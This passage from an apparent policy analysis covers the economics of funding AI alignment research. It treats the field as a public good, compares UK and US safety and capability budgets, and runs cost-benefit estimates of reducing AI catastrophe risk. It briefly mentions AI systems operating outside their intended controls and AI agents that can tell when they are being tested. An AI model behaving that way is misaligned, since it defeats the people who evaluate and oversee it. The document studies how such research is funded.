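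The joint fund that takes 20 from each country does not raise total funding, because each country cuts its own contribution by 20. The larger fund does, because it takes more than the countries would have given. *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), a set of lecture notes, draws the same conclusion about a national government that taxes its citizens to support a cause they already give to. The tax raises total funding only once it has completely replaced private giving.

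Money from an outside donor is more effective at raising total research funding, but a gift of 30 units adds only 10. The gift in effect makes both countries slightly richer. They spend part of that gain on research and keep the rest by cutting their own contributions by a combined 20 units.

These results are exact only under strict conditions. According to the lecture notes, they fail if donors enjoy giving for its own sake, which economists call *warm glow*, or if donors benefit more from their own contributions than from other people's. Both seem likely for governments, which like to announce national programs and have the researchers nearby. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that the result also fails if countries take into account how their contributions affect the relative prices of other goods, even when the countries are identical. Barbieri and Malueg find that when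 contributors have private information, a new dollar may displace less than a dollar, exactly a dollar or more than a dollar.

Complete crowding out also requires each government to know what the others are spending on the same work and to adjust its budget accordingly. That seems unlikely because alignment research is so hard to define. Partial crowding out is more plausible, for instance when a minister turns down a proposal because another country has just opened an institute for the same purpose.

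### Sums, best efforts and weakest links

So far a dollar has counted equally whoever spent it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that this is true only of some public goods, those for which everyone's efforts add up. For a *best-shot good*, only the largest single effort matters, and for a *weakest-link good*, only the smallest. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, sorts global public goods into the same three types and calls them aggregate efforts, single best efforts and weakest links. In the formulas below, gᵢ is what country i puts in and X is the amount of the good that everybody gets.

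| Type | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efforts add up | X = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ | Halting damage to the ozone layer |
| Best shot | X = max(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ) | Building a satellite navigation system |
| Weakest link | X = min(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ) | Eradicating polio |

Anomaly (2009) gives these examples in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book. One country can build a navigation system or an asteroid-deflection system for everybody. Polio can return from any country that fails to eliminate it. Climate change belongs in the same category as ozone depletion, because Monaco's emissions are too small to undo what the large countries do.

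Hirshleifer found that underfunding is worse for best-shot goods than for goods for which efforts add up. A contribution to a best-shot good is useless unless it beats the largest one, so no country can top up another's effort. If the $40 billion example worked this way, with X in place of G, country A might still pay $10 billion. But B paying $8 billion and A paying nothing would now also be an equilibrium. To improve on B's project, A would have to spend the full $10 billion, and the improvement would be worth only about $2 billion to it. C could be the sole payer in the same way, at $6 billion. Each of the three would prefer one of the others to go ahead, and they may lose time waiting to see who will. Anomaly says that a country may gain by paying for the whole of such a good and still hold back in the hope that somebody else will pay.

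Countries gain nothing by free-riding on a weakest-link good, because a country that cuts its own effort also cuts what it receives. Suppose all eleven countries in the example have to make the effort themselves. The eight smallest would stop at $2 billion each, and the three larger ones would gain nothing by spending more. The best level for the world would be about $3.6 billion each, so the countries would reach 55% of the optimum, compared with 25% when efforts add up. If they all had equal shares of the benefit, they could reach the optimum.

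They could also get stuck at a much lower level of spending. If everybody expects the others to spend only $1 billion, nobody has a reason to spend more, so mutual confidence matters a great deal. Varian adds that when the parties differ in their costs, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more of them join, because each newcomer may be the weakest. Rich countries may then do better to help the weakest country than to spend more at home, which Anomaly sees as a reason for them to care about the stability of poor states.

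Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) reports laboratory experiments that strongly support this ordering. People free-rode least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods. The paper also notes that people generally free-ride far less than the traditional theory predicts.

Many real goods lie between these types. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to the earlier article, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. If all the weights are 1, efforts add up. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have weights of 0, the good is a pure weakest link. Cornes (2007) calls the cases in between "weaker link" and "better shot".

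### Where alignment research fits

Finding an alignment method and getting developers to use it are different tasks, and efforts may combine differently in each. Ho and colleagues make a similar distinction when they write that international support for safety research may be worthwhile if it speeds up progress or spreads the results more widely.

Discovery has some features of a best-shot good. Hirshleifer expects the best-shot rule to apply when there is one prize of overwhelming importance and anyone's effort might win it. A reliable way to align very capable systems would be such a prize, because once one laboratory had published it, the second-best method would hardly matter. Some of the work also requires access to a leading model and a lot of computing power, so ten small programs may be unable to do what one large program can.

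But most of the progress so far looks cumulative. The Anthropic researchers who trained Claude on advice conversations built on earlier work on constitutions and on published tests for blackmail. Whatever other laboratories learn by adapting the method adds to this knowledge. Even if only a single breakthrough matters, nobody knows in advance who will make it, and several teams with different ideas have a better chance than one. Discovery is probably closest to Cornes's "better shot", in which the largest programs matter most but the others still add something. The standard result about underfunding then holds, and large countries may also wait for each other to act.

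Adoption may be closer to a weakest link, where everyone's safety depends heavily on the least careful developer. Ho and colleagues argue that AI products and accidents cross borders so easily that a country's own rules may fail to protect even its own people. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a global disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 41%. If research produces a method that cuts each developer's risk to 1%, the chance falls to about 5% if all five use it, but only to about 14% if one refuses. More research spending could not bring the chance below 10% while that developer refused, even if it produced a perfect method.

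There may also be more than five developers. In 2023, Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. As it falls, more developers can build systems that only the leaders could build before, and any one of them might skip the safety work.

However, most alignment failures are not global disasters. If a model gives its users bad advice, the harm depends on how many people use it, and a method adopted by developers with 90% of the users prevents most of it. A minor developer with an old model may matter as little as Monaco does to the climate. Developers who use good methods may also be able to protect others, for example by finding security flaws before a badly behaved system exploits them. For everyday failures, the benefit of adoption is more like a sum across developers, with the largest counting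 most. The weakest-link formula fits best when one system could do enormous damage by itself.

If it does fit, well-funded research could fail to protect anyone, and the remedy would have to give the last developer a reason to comply. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, gave countries a reason to join by imposing trade sanctions on those that stayed outside once enough others had joined. Anomaly thinks it also helped that the banned chemicals had cheap substitutes, whereas alternatives to fossil fuels cost much more. By the same reasoning, research that makes alignment methods cheaper to use may protect more people than research that makes them slightly better.

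A finance ministry that expects some developers to ignore the results of alignment research has reason to spend less on it, even if it fully counts the benefits to other countries. Its small budget would look like free-riding but have a different cause, and an international fund that paid the ministry's share would not make those developers use the results.

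## What governments spend on AI safety and on AI capability

The American and British governments both plan to spend several times as much on making AI more powerful and more widely used as on making it safe, though the ratio depends on how each kind of spending is defined. Under defensible definitions, Britain plans to spend between about £2 and £10 on capability for each £1 on safety, and the United States between about $9 and $200 for each $1. The budget documents behind these figures give no total for alignment research alone.

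The comparison covers only these two governments. The EU, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, India and China also fund AI, so the sums below are not a world total, and the ratios may be quite different elsewhere.

### How to read a budget figure

In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). For the same fiscal year, Congress gave $10 million to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. The 500-to-1 ratio between these figures means little, because the $10 million is one year's budget and the $5 billion is a promise with no stated period.

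US federal research funding goes through several stages before it reaches a researcher. Congress may *authorize* a level of spending, which only permits it. The president requests an amount each year, and Congress then *appropriates*, or actually provides, the money. The House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), shows how far apart these amounts can be for the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research. Congress had authorized $18.9 billion for fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027), but the president requested $4.0 billion. Congress had appropriated $8.75 billion for the year before. Even appropriated money may not arrive. Kovac reported that lawmakers at the hearing asked about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government was holding up.

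British plans can also change. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) published research budgets up to 2029/30 but described them as a guide, since it may move money between years or take it from programs that underspend. Some funding is also conditional. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder, promised up to £60 million for two AI research labs. Each was to get about £8 million at first, with the rest depending on an assessment in autumn 2026. According to the trade association techUK, the government also offered £100 million to buy AI hardware from British startups, subject to due diligence.

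A funding total that covers several years can make a cut look like an increase. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million over four years for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models and researches how to reduce their risks. That is £60 million a year, less than AISI's 2025/26 budget of £66 million. DSIT said the money would maintain current operations.

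The same money can also appear in more than one announcement. In February 2026 the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* publicized a record £1.6 billion for AI from UKRI for 2026 to 2030. In its account of the strategy, UKRI lists up to £250 million for cloud computing, up to £137 million for AI in science and £36 million for a Cambridge supercomputer, and acknowledges that all three had been announced before. The £1.6 billion includes work that UKRI does for DSIT. DSIT has £2 billion of its own for the government's AI action plan, covering 2026/27 to 2029/30 according to Highways Magazine. Part of that money expands the same pool of research computers, so adding the two totals probably counts some money twice.

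Ministers often mention private money alongside public spending. According to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report, five "growth zones" for data centers have unlocked billions of pounds of private investment. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* promised £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits, which let the laboratory use the companies' models without paying, are not public spending and may cost the companies much less than £200 million to provide.

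### The figures

The laboratory was part of a larger AI package in the October Budget, which also gave AISI another £120 million. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, lists the support for British industry: £60 million more for a fund that invests in AI companies, £60 million for buying research and development, £18 million for a chip design academy and £30 million for local AI partnerships. On Budget day the government added £40 million for a unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, according to Koopman (2026) in *Budget 2026*.

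In the United States, a letter to Congress from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations (ARI, 2026) puts AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at $55 million for fiscal 2026. That sum includes the $10 million for CAISI, which is part of NIST. The House Science Committee's figure for NIST's AI work is $56.0 million.

| Program | Amount | Period | Status | Source |
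|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | | |
| CAISI | $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Enacted | ARI |
| CAISI | $27 million | Fiscal 2027 | Requested | House Science Committee |
| All AI work at NIST, including CAISI | $56 million | Fiscal 2026 | Enacted | House Science Committee |
| All AI work at NIST, including CAISI | $73 million | Fiscal 2027 | Requested | House Science Committee |
| AI research at NSF | $655.2 million | Fiscal 2027 | Requested | House Science Committee |
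| Genesis Mission (AI for science) | $5 billion | Not stated | Pledged July 2026 | Kovac |
| Preparing scientific data for AI | $150 million | Not stated | Enacted July 2025 | House Science Committee |
| AI at the nuclear weapons agency | $115 million | Not stated | Enacted July 2025 | House Science Committee |
| **United Kingdom** | | | | |
| AISI | £66 million | 2025/26 | Planned | DSIT |
| AISI | £60 million a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Planned | DSIT |
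| AISI, additional money | £120 million | None given with the award | Announced October 2026 | HM Treasury |
| Unit for AI systems outside their controls | £40 million | Not stated | Announced October 2026 | Koopman |
| AI and biosecurity | £165 million | None given with the award | Announced October 2026 | HM Treasury |
| AI and cyber defense | £130 million | None given with the award | Announced October 2026 | HM Treasury |
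| AI at UKRI | £1.6 billion | 2026 to 2030 | Planned | UK government |
| AI action plan, including £240 million for AISI | £2 billion | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Planned | Civil Service World |
| Companies, chips and local partnerships | £168 million | Not stated | Announced October 2026 | Stan |

The lack of a stated period matters most for AISI's £120 million. If the institute receives the money in equal parts over the three years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year. If it receives it all in one year, its budget will rise to £180 million and then fall back to £60 million. Spreading the money over three years would let AISI hire permanent staff, while a single-year increase would be better suited to equipment or one-off grants.

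Before October, AISI's budget was falling behind the rest of British research. DSIT planned to hold it at £60 million in cash terms, which buys less each year as prices rise. Under the same plan, UKRI's total budget grows from £8.8 billion in 2025/26 to almost £10 billion in 2029/30, and the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds scientific and technological breakthroughs, more than doubles from £184 million to £400 million.

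Changes in an agency's total budget can make AI's share of it misleading. At NIST, that share would rise from 3% in fiscal 2026 to almost 9% under the 2027 request, mostly because the request cuts the rest of the agency. AI funding itself would grow by only $17 million. Of the $1.85 billion that NIST received in 2026, $663 million was for one-time projects chosen by members of Congress.

### What the safety money pays for

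CAISI mostly does testing. About $11 million of the increase the president requested for 2027 would go to evaluating American and foreign AI systems for their capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million would pay for publishing evaluations and for promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". Another stated purpose of the expansion is to speed up innovation and spread American AI abroad. CAISI's budget is therefore partly for promoting AI, though an evaluation that finds a dangerous flaw is useful regardless of why it was funded.

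The rest of NIST's AI money is harder to classify. The ARI letter describes work on interpretability, testing, security and evaluation. Interpretability can be a form of alignment research, but the letter gives no amount for it. NIST also helps develop technical standards, which may make AI safer or may just make it easier to sell.

DSIT gives AISI's budget as a single line, without separating testing from research. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes one AISI research program, which has £5 million for grants of up to £200,000 each, enough for at least 25 projects. The subjects include preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure, so the fund covers more than alignment. AISI also leads the Alignment Project, a joint fund specifically for alignment research.

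Larger research budgets may include alignment work that isn't listed separately. "Responsible and trustworthy AI" is one of six priorities in UKRI's strategy, and UKRI lists explainable AI and systems that keep a human involved among Britain's strengths. The strategy's announcements don't give an amount for that priority or for those strengths. DSIT's plan gives one total for everything ARIA does, and the House Science Committee gives one total for all of NSF's AI research.

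Much of the money in the October package pays for using AI to defend people rather than for making AI itself safe. The biosecurity laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats, whether or not AI helped create them. The £60 million National Cyber Shield will use AI agents to protect British networks. It counts as safety spending because it defends against attackers who use AI, but also as capability spending because it spreads the use of AI and includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cybersecurity companies.

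The same package also funds research that may be valuable but makes AI neither safer nor more powerful. This includes £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute and £10 million a year for studying how AI will change jobs.

### Two ratios for each country

A narrow ratio between safety and capability spending counts only the national testing institute's budget as safety and defines capability broadly. A generous ratio counts as much as possible as safety and only the main research funder's AI budget as capability.

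| | Safety | Capability | Capability money per unit of safety money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK, narrow** | £360 million: AISI | £3.53 billion: UKRI's AI money, the rest of the action plan and the October support for industry | 9.8 |
| **UK, generous** | £695 million: AISI, the unit for AI systems outside their controls, biosecurity and cyber defense | £1.6 billion: UKRI's AI money | 2.3 |
| **US, narrow** | $27 million: CAISI | $1.66 billion: NSF's AI money and one-fifth of the Genesis pledge | 61 |
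| **US, generous** | $73 million: all of NIST's AI work | $655 million: NSF's AI money | 9.0 |

The British figures are totals for the four years to March 2030, assuming the government spends all of the October money by then. The American figures are for fiscal 2027 and depend on Congress agreeing to the request.

Double counting could make the narrow British ratio too high. If all of UKRI's £1.6 billion were part of the £2 billion action plan, capability spending would be £1.93 billion and the ratio would fall from 9.8 to 5.4. The overlap can't be that large, because the action plan also includes DSIT's Sovereign AI Unit, which has up to £500 million to invest in British AI companies. The true ratio is probably between 5.4 and 9.8. Before the October Budget, the same method would have given a ratio of 14.

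Britain's relatively low ratio of capability to safety spending depends heavily on counting cyber defense and biosecurity as safety. Counting them as capability spending instead, on the grounds that both programs use AI rather than study its risks, roughly doubles the ratio to 4.7. Counting the £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic as safety spending would lower it to 1.8 with no additional government spending.

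The narrow American ratio is the least certain of the four, because nobody has said how many years the Genesis Mission's $5 billion will cover. An executive order launched the mission in November 2025 and directed the Department of Energy to connect supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data through an AI platform, aiming to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, so it may include some of NSF's $655 million. The table below shows the narrow ratio under different assumptions.

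| Genesis money lasts | All of NSF's AI money is part of Genesis | None of it is |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 185 | 209 |
| Five years | 37 | 61 |

These figures also assume that CAISI gets the $27 million in the request. If Congress kept CAISI's funding at $10 million, the ratio would rise from 61 to 166.

A ratio for fiscal 2026 would avoid relying on budget requests, but NSF's budget documents give no estimate of its AI spending for that year. The House Science Committee compares the 2027 request with NSF's plan for 2025, and by that comparison AI research at NSF would shrink. The generous American ratio would then improve partly because the government was spending less on AI research in universities, which would not fund any additional safety experiments.

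### Money that could change the ratios

Safety research that isn't listed separately in general science budgets could affect these ratios more than any change to CAISI's budget. If a tenth of NSF's AI money went to safety, that would be about $66 million, more than twice what the president requested for CAISI. Counting it as safety rather than capability spending would cut the generous American ratio from 9.0 to 4.3. A tenth of UKRI's AI money would be £160 million over four years, and reclassifying it would lower the generous British ratio from 2.3 to 1.7. The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration. Finding the real share would require reading individual grants, and people would still disagree about how to classify some of them.

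General-purpose computers create the opposite problem. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the British government had pledged up to £750 million for a new supercomputer at Edinburgh University, open to scientists at every British university. Some of them will use it to develop AI and others for unrelated work. Counting the full pledge as capability spending would raise the narrow British ratio from 9.8 to 11.9. Alignment researchers also need computers, so some of the spending on it could count as safety spending.

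The largest omissions are probably military. Apart from the $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency, the American figures cover civilian programs, and the British ones leave out the Ministry of Defence. Armed forces spend money on making their AI systems reliable as well as powerful, but including this spending would most likely widen the gap. So would including American subsidies for chip factories, worth tens of billions of dollars, although those chips also go into phones and cars.

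None of these corrections seems likely to reverse the basic result. More than a quarter of UKRI's AI money would have to be going to safety research not labelled as such to bring even the generous British ratio down to 1. In the United States, more than 40% of NSF's AI money would have to be going to such research.

### What the figures mean for the free-riding argument

The ratios reflect priorities, but they can't show that safety spending is too low. A city spends far more on buildings than on its fire department, and that alone doesn't mean the fire department needs more money. Under Samuelson's condition, the right level of spending depends on how much the next dollar would benefit all countries together. If good alignment researchers were so scarce that more money would only raise their salaries, $27 million might be about right. But even a ratio of 2 to 1 could leave safety underfunded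 if many promising projects were going without money.

The October package fits the premise that governments mainly count the benefits to their own people. Excluding smaller cybersecurity grants, it included £455 million for safety, broadly defined. Only £120 million of that, about a quarter, went to AISI, whose tests can lead developers to fix models used around the world. The other £335 million was for protection against biological threats, cyberattacks and AI systems outside their controls, much of which benefits Britain first. HM Treasury also presented the security spending as a way to give investors confidence to build in Britain.

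But ministers may have paid for cyber defense simply because the danger was in the news. In the week before the announcement, software flaws had forced government websites across Europe offline, and the AI minister said that AI tools had found 500 unknown flaws in parts of the British public sector, as Stan reported. Some of the benefits also go abroad, since early warning of an epidemic helps neighboring countries.

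The two institutes' budgets fit less well with the theory that the country with the most to gain pays the most, as the United States did in NATO. AISI's £60 million a year is worth about $80 million at the October exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is eight times what Congress gave CAISI for fiscal 2026, although the American economy is far larger and most of the leading AI companies are American. Even if CAISI gets its $27 million, AISI will have about three times as much, without counting any of the new £120 million.

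An institute's budget is only part of a country's safety spending, and the United States may fund more alignment research through the NSF and its military than Britain does in total. Britain may also be paying for private benefits, such as the expertise and influence that a large institute brings. Still, if the United States were simply the large country paying for everyone else, it would be odd for it to spend so little on its testing institute.

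## Whether the United States would pay for alignment research alone

A public good can sometimes be supplied without cooperation. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, called a group *privileged* if at least one member gains enough from a good to supply some of it whatever the others do. A shipping company that owns most of the boats in a harbor may build a lighthouse for its own ships, and the fishermen then use the light for free. In a large group where no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, nobody has a selfish reason to contribute.

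In symbols, let Bᵢ(G) be what member i gains when total spending on the good is G. The group is privileged if, for some member and some level of spending,

Bᵢ(G) > G

Such a group may still get too little of the good, as in the $40 billion example, where country A stopped at a quarter of the global optimum.

The United States is the obvious candidate for country A, since it has about a quarter of the world economy and most of the leading AI companies. Its *national optimum* is the level of funding at which the last dollar yields one dollar of benefit to Americans. Even a government that valued only benefits to Americans would want total funding to reach that level. If total funding is below that level and the United States still doesn't pay for more, free-riding on other countries is a poor explanation.

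### What a small cut in risk is worth to Americans

Federal agencies routinely put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, based largely on how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,400 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $14 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call this amount the *value of a statistical life*. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million.

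Now suppose that a research program cuts the chance of an AI disaster that kills everyone by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. For 340 million Americans, that is worth

340,000,000 × 0.0001 × $14.2 million ≈ $483 billion

The previous year's figure gives $466 billion. With either figure, the United States would gain from the program even if it cost $400 billion and every other country got the protection free.

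The calculation leaves out deaths abroad, future generations and smaller disasters, all of which would raise the total. It also leaves out discounting, which at 7% a year would reduce a $483 billion benefit ten years away to about $245 billion today. It is also unclear whether a value based on dangerous jobs applies to a disaster in which everyone dies together.

These corrections matter much less than the assumed 0.01-point reduction in risk, because a given research budget might achieve that, a thousandth of it, or nothing. It is more useful to calculate how effective the research must be to justify its cost. Multiplying 340 million people by $14.2 million gives $4.8 quadrillion, so an extra $1 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by about 1 in 4.8 million.

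### Shulman and Thornley's package

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They wanted to show that the case for spending more doesn't depend on giving weight to people not yet born.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take the chance of one in the next century from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates: 10% from AI, 5% from nuclear war and 3% from engineered pandemics. Together these come to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk stays constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

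The package would cost about $320 billion over a decade, which the paper rounds up to $400 billion. Most of the money would go to biodefense, including $122 billion for a network that monitors water for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion.

Shulman and Thornley assume that the package cuts the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the bottom of the official range for 2021. Discounted at 7% for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion. About 80% of it would go to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley find other assumptions more reasonable: a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate. The benefit is then about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

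They base the 0.1 percentage points on a thought experiment rather than on evidence about the measures. They ask the reader to imagine a great many worlds that fit what we know, and they judge it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Given their estimate of the total risk, the package would only need to remove about 5% of it. A reader who puts the total risk below 0.1% can't accept this assumption.

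The result also applies to the package as a whole, and a package can be worth its cost even if one part is useless. On their cautious assumptions, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000, but they don't estimate whether it would cut the risk by that much.

### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, deals with AI alone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a typical person who divides their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. If x is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, the remaining risk is

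δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that fraction. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and the risk arrives after ten years. The baseline also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Jones values an American life at $10 million and gives future generations no weight.

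| Case | Best share of GDP to spend each year, according to Jones |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Optimal spending falls to zero if the initial risk is 0.1%, or if money is a fifth as effective as in the baseline. Jones also tried 10 million random combinations of the inputs, and optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

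But the baseline answer can't be right given Jones's own inputs. Jones values eliminating all the removable risk at about 60% of one year's income, so no plan that costs more than that can be worth it. Spending 15.8% of income each year for ten years costs 158% of one year's income and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The formula appears to include the effect of ten years' spending but the cost of only one.

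If the cost covers all ten years, the best level of spending under the baseline inputs is zero, because spending a year's income would achieve only half of a reduction in risk that is worth 60% of a year's income. Higher estimates of the risk still justify a great deal of spending. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a 5% risk, the best level of spending in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP.

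### When free-riding could explain American spending

Both analyses put such a high value on preventing a disaster that whether the United States would pay alone depends mainly on how much each dollar reduces the risk. The table compares their assumptions about that reduction with the break-even points, which are calculated at $14.2 million per life with no discounting. The last row is based on the assumption that benefits are proportional to income, so the world gains about four times as much as the United States.

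| | Cut in risk from $1 billion | Worth to Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley's package | 1 in 400,000 | About $7 billion |
| Break-even for the United States | 1 in 4.8 million | $1 billion |
| Jones's baseline | 1 in 8.3 million | About $0.6 billion |
| Break-even for the world | 1 in 19 million | $0.25 billion |

Free-riding can explain why the United States doesn't spend another $1 billion only if the effect on risk lies between the break-even points for the world and for the United States. If the effect is larger, the country should spend the money for its own benefit, and if it is smaller, the spending isn't worth it even for the whole world. Shulman and Thornley give an example of the middle case. A $1 trillion project that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost more than the $646 billion it is worth to Americans, but a coalition that split the cost would gain.

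The break-even points for the United States and the world differ only by a factor of four, while reasonable guesses about the effect of research differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, so it would be something of a coincidence if the true effect fell between the two points. The gap is wider if we also value every foreign life at $14.2 million, because the world's break-even point then falls to about 1 in 116 million.

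Jones's baseline lies between them, so free-riding would matter on that assumption. But Jones chose the assumption for budgets of trillions of dollars, and under the formula, the first billion is hardly more useful than the thousandth. Federal spending labelled as AI safety is in the tens of millions, so some of the best projects are probably still unfunded. Even the $73 million that the president requested for all of NIST's AI work in fiscal 2027 would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 1 in 66 million.

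If Shulman and Thornley's assumption is even roughly right for AI research, American spending is far below the national optimum, and free-riding between countries cannot be the main reason. But nobody has shown that the assumption is right, and a government might reject it for several reasons.

### If officials think the danger is remote

An official who thinks an AI disaster is far less likely than Ord estimates will see less value in preventing one. The more of the risk research can remove, the lower the official's estimate would have to be before paying for the research alone stopped being worthwhile for the United States.

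| Chance of a disaster that kills everyone | Share of it that $1 billion must remove to break even |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.002% |
| 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 1 in a million | 21% |

Even someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 should fund the research if $1 billion would remove one five-hundredth of that risk. Doubt about the risk therefore justifies very low spending only if it is extreme or combined with doubt that the research would work.

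Some officials may hold such views, and the evidence against them isn't strong. Shulman and Thornley call their AI estimates the most speculative of the three and note that AI researchers' answers to an earlier survey varied implausibly with minor changes in wording. Officials may also not think in probabilities. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the White House said President Trump had commissioned a council of science advisers to report on the risks.

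If officials underestimate the danger, better evidence would raise American spending more than a cost-sharing agreement would. If their low estimates are correct, the optimal level of global spending is lower too, and the world may not be underfunding the research.

### What the government has said it will fund

The Trump administration has called for some of this research. Its *2025 AI Action Plan*, published that July, called for a new national strategy for AI research and development. It also told the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for the US military, to start a program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to deliberate attacks. The plan's reason, as quoted by Breaking Defense, was that engineers often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes such models hard to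 use where lives are at stake.

The program, AI Forge, began in 2026. DARPA runs it with NSF and in collaboration with CAISI. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies helped choose the research problems at a workshop in January. University teams will do the research, with access to the leading developers' computing power and models.

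Much of DARPA's work on AI control is alignment research under another name. DARPA defines AI control as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent", which is broader than the usual meaning and close to alignment. Its research problems include how to build models that recognize the limits of their competence and ask a person for help when the stakes are high, and how to test AI agents that can tell when they are being tested.

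DARPA says projects will cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year. As of late August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. Giving every institution $3 million would cost $387 million, which would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 1 in 12 million.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish CAISI, the testing center, in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The authorization would not itself provide any money.

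By November the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader, and it had stopped publishing its research. ABC News also reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics feared political interference, while others thought closer ties to the president might bring the center more money.

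### Whether money would buy progress

A larger budget may not produce much more research. Alignment researchers need experience that takes years to acquire, and if there are too few of them, new grants may just raise salaries or move people between employers. There may also be too few promising ideas. And outsiders can't study the inner workings of the most capable models unless the developers let them.

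Unspent science funding is weak evidence for this objection. *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, reported that NSF had left $1 billion unspent. That figure covers science in general, and in July members of Congress had complained that the government was holding up about that much in NSF grants. An agency's failure to issue grants is little evidence of whether researchers could have used the money.

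DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities about taking part in AI Forge, which suggests that many researchers are willing. These were only expressions of interest, and a computer science department that wants a grant can't necessarily do good alignment research. But the program offers access to leading models, which removes one obstacle. More researchers may also be looking for work, since overall federal funding for science is set to fall in 2027, as Kovac reported.

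Automation may weaken the objection further. Anthropic's system for automated alignment research uses computing power to run experiments with less human labor, and a government can buy computing power much faster than it can train scientists. People still have to choose the problems and judge whether a fix for a small model will work on a larger one.

The talent shortage is a better argument against a sudden tenfold increase in funding than against a gradual one. Funding doctoral students and junior researchers may achieve little in the first year, but a larger program would need them later. A government that expects very capable AI within two or three years has less reason to fund doctorates and more reason to fund computing power and experienced researchers from neighboring fields.

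### What companies leave undone

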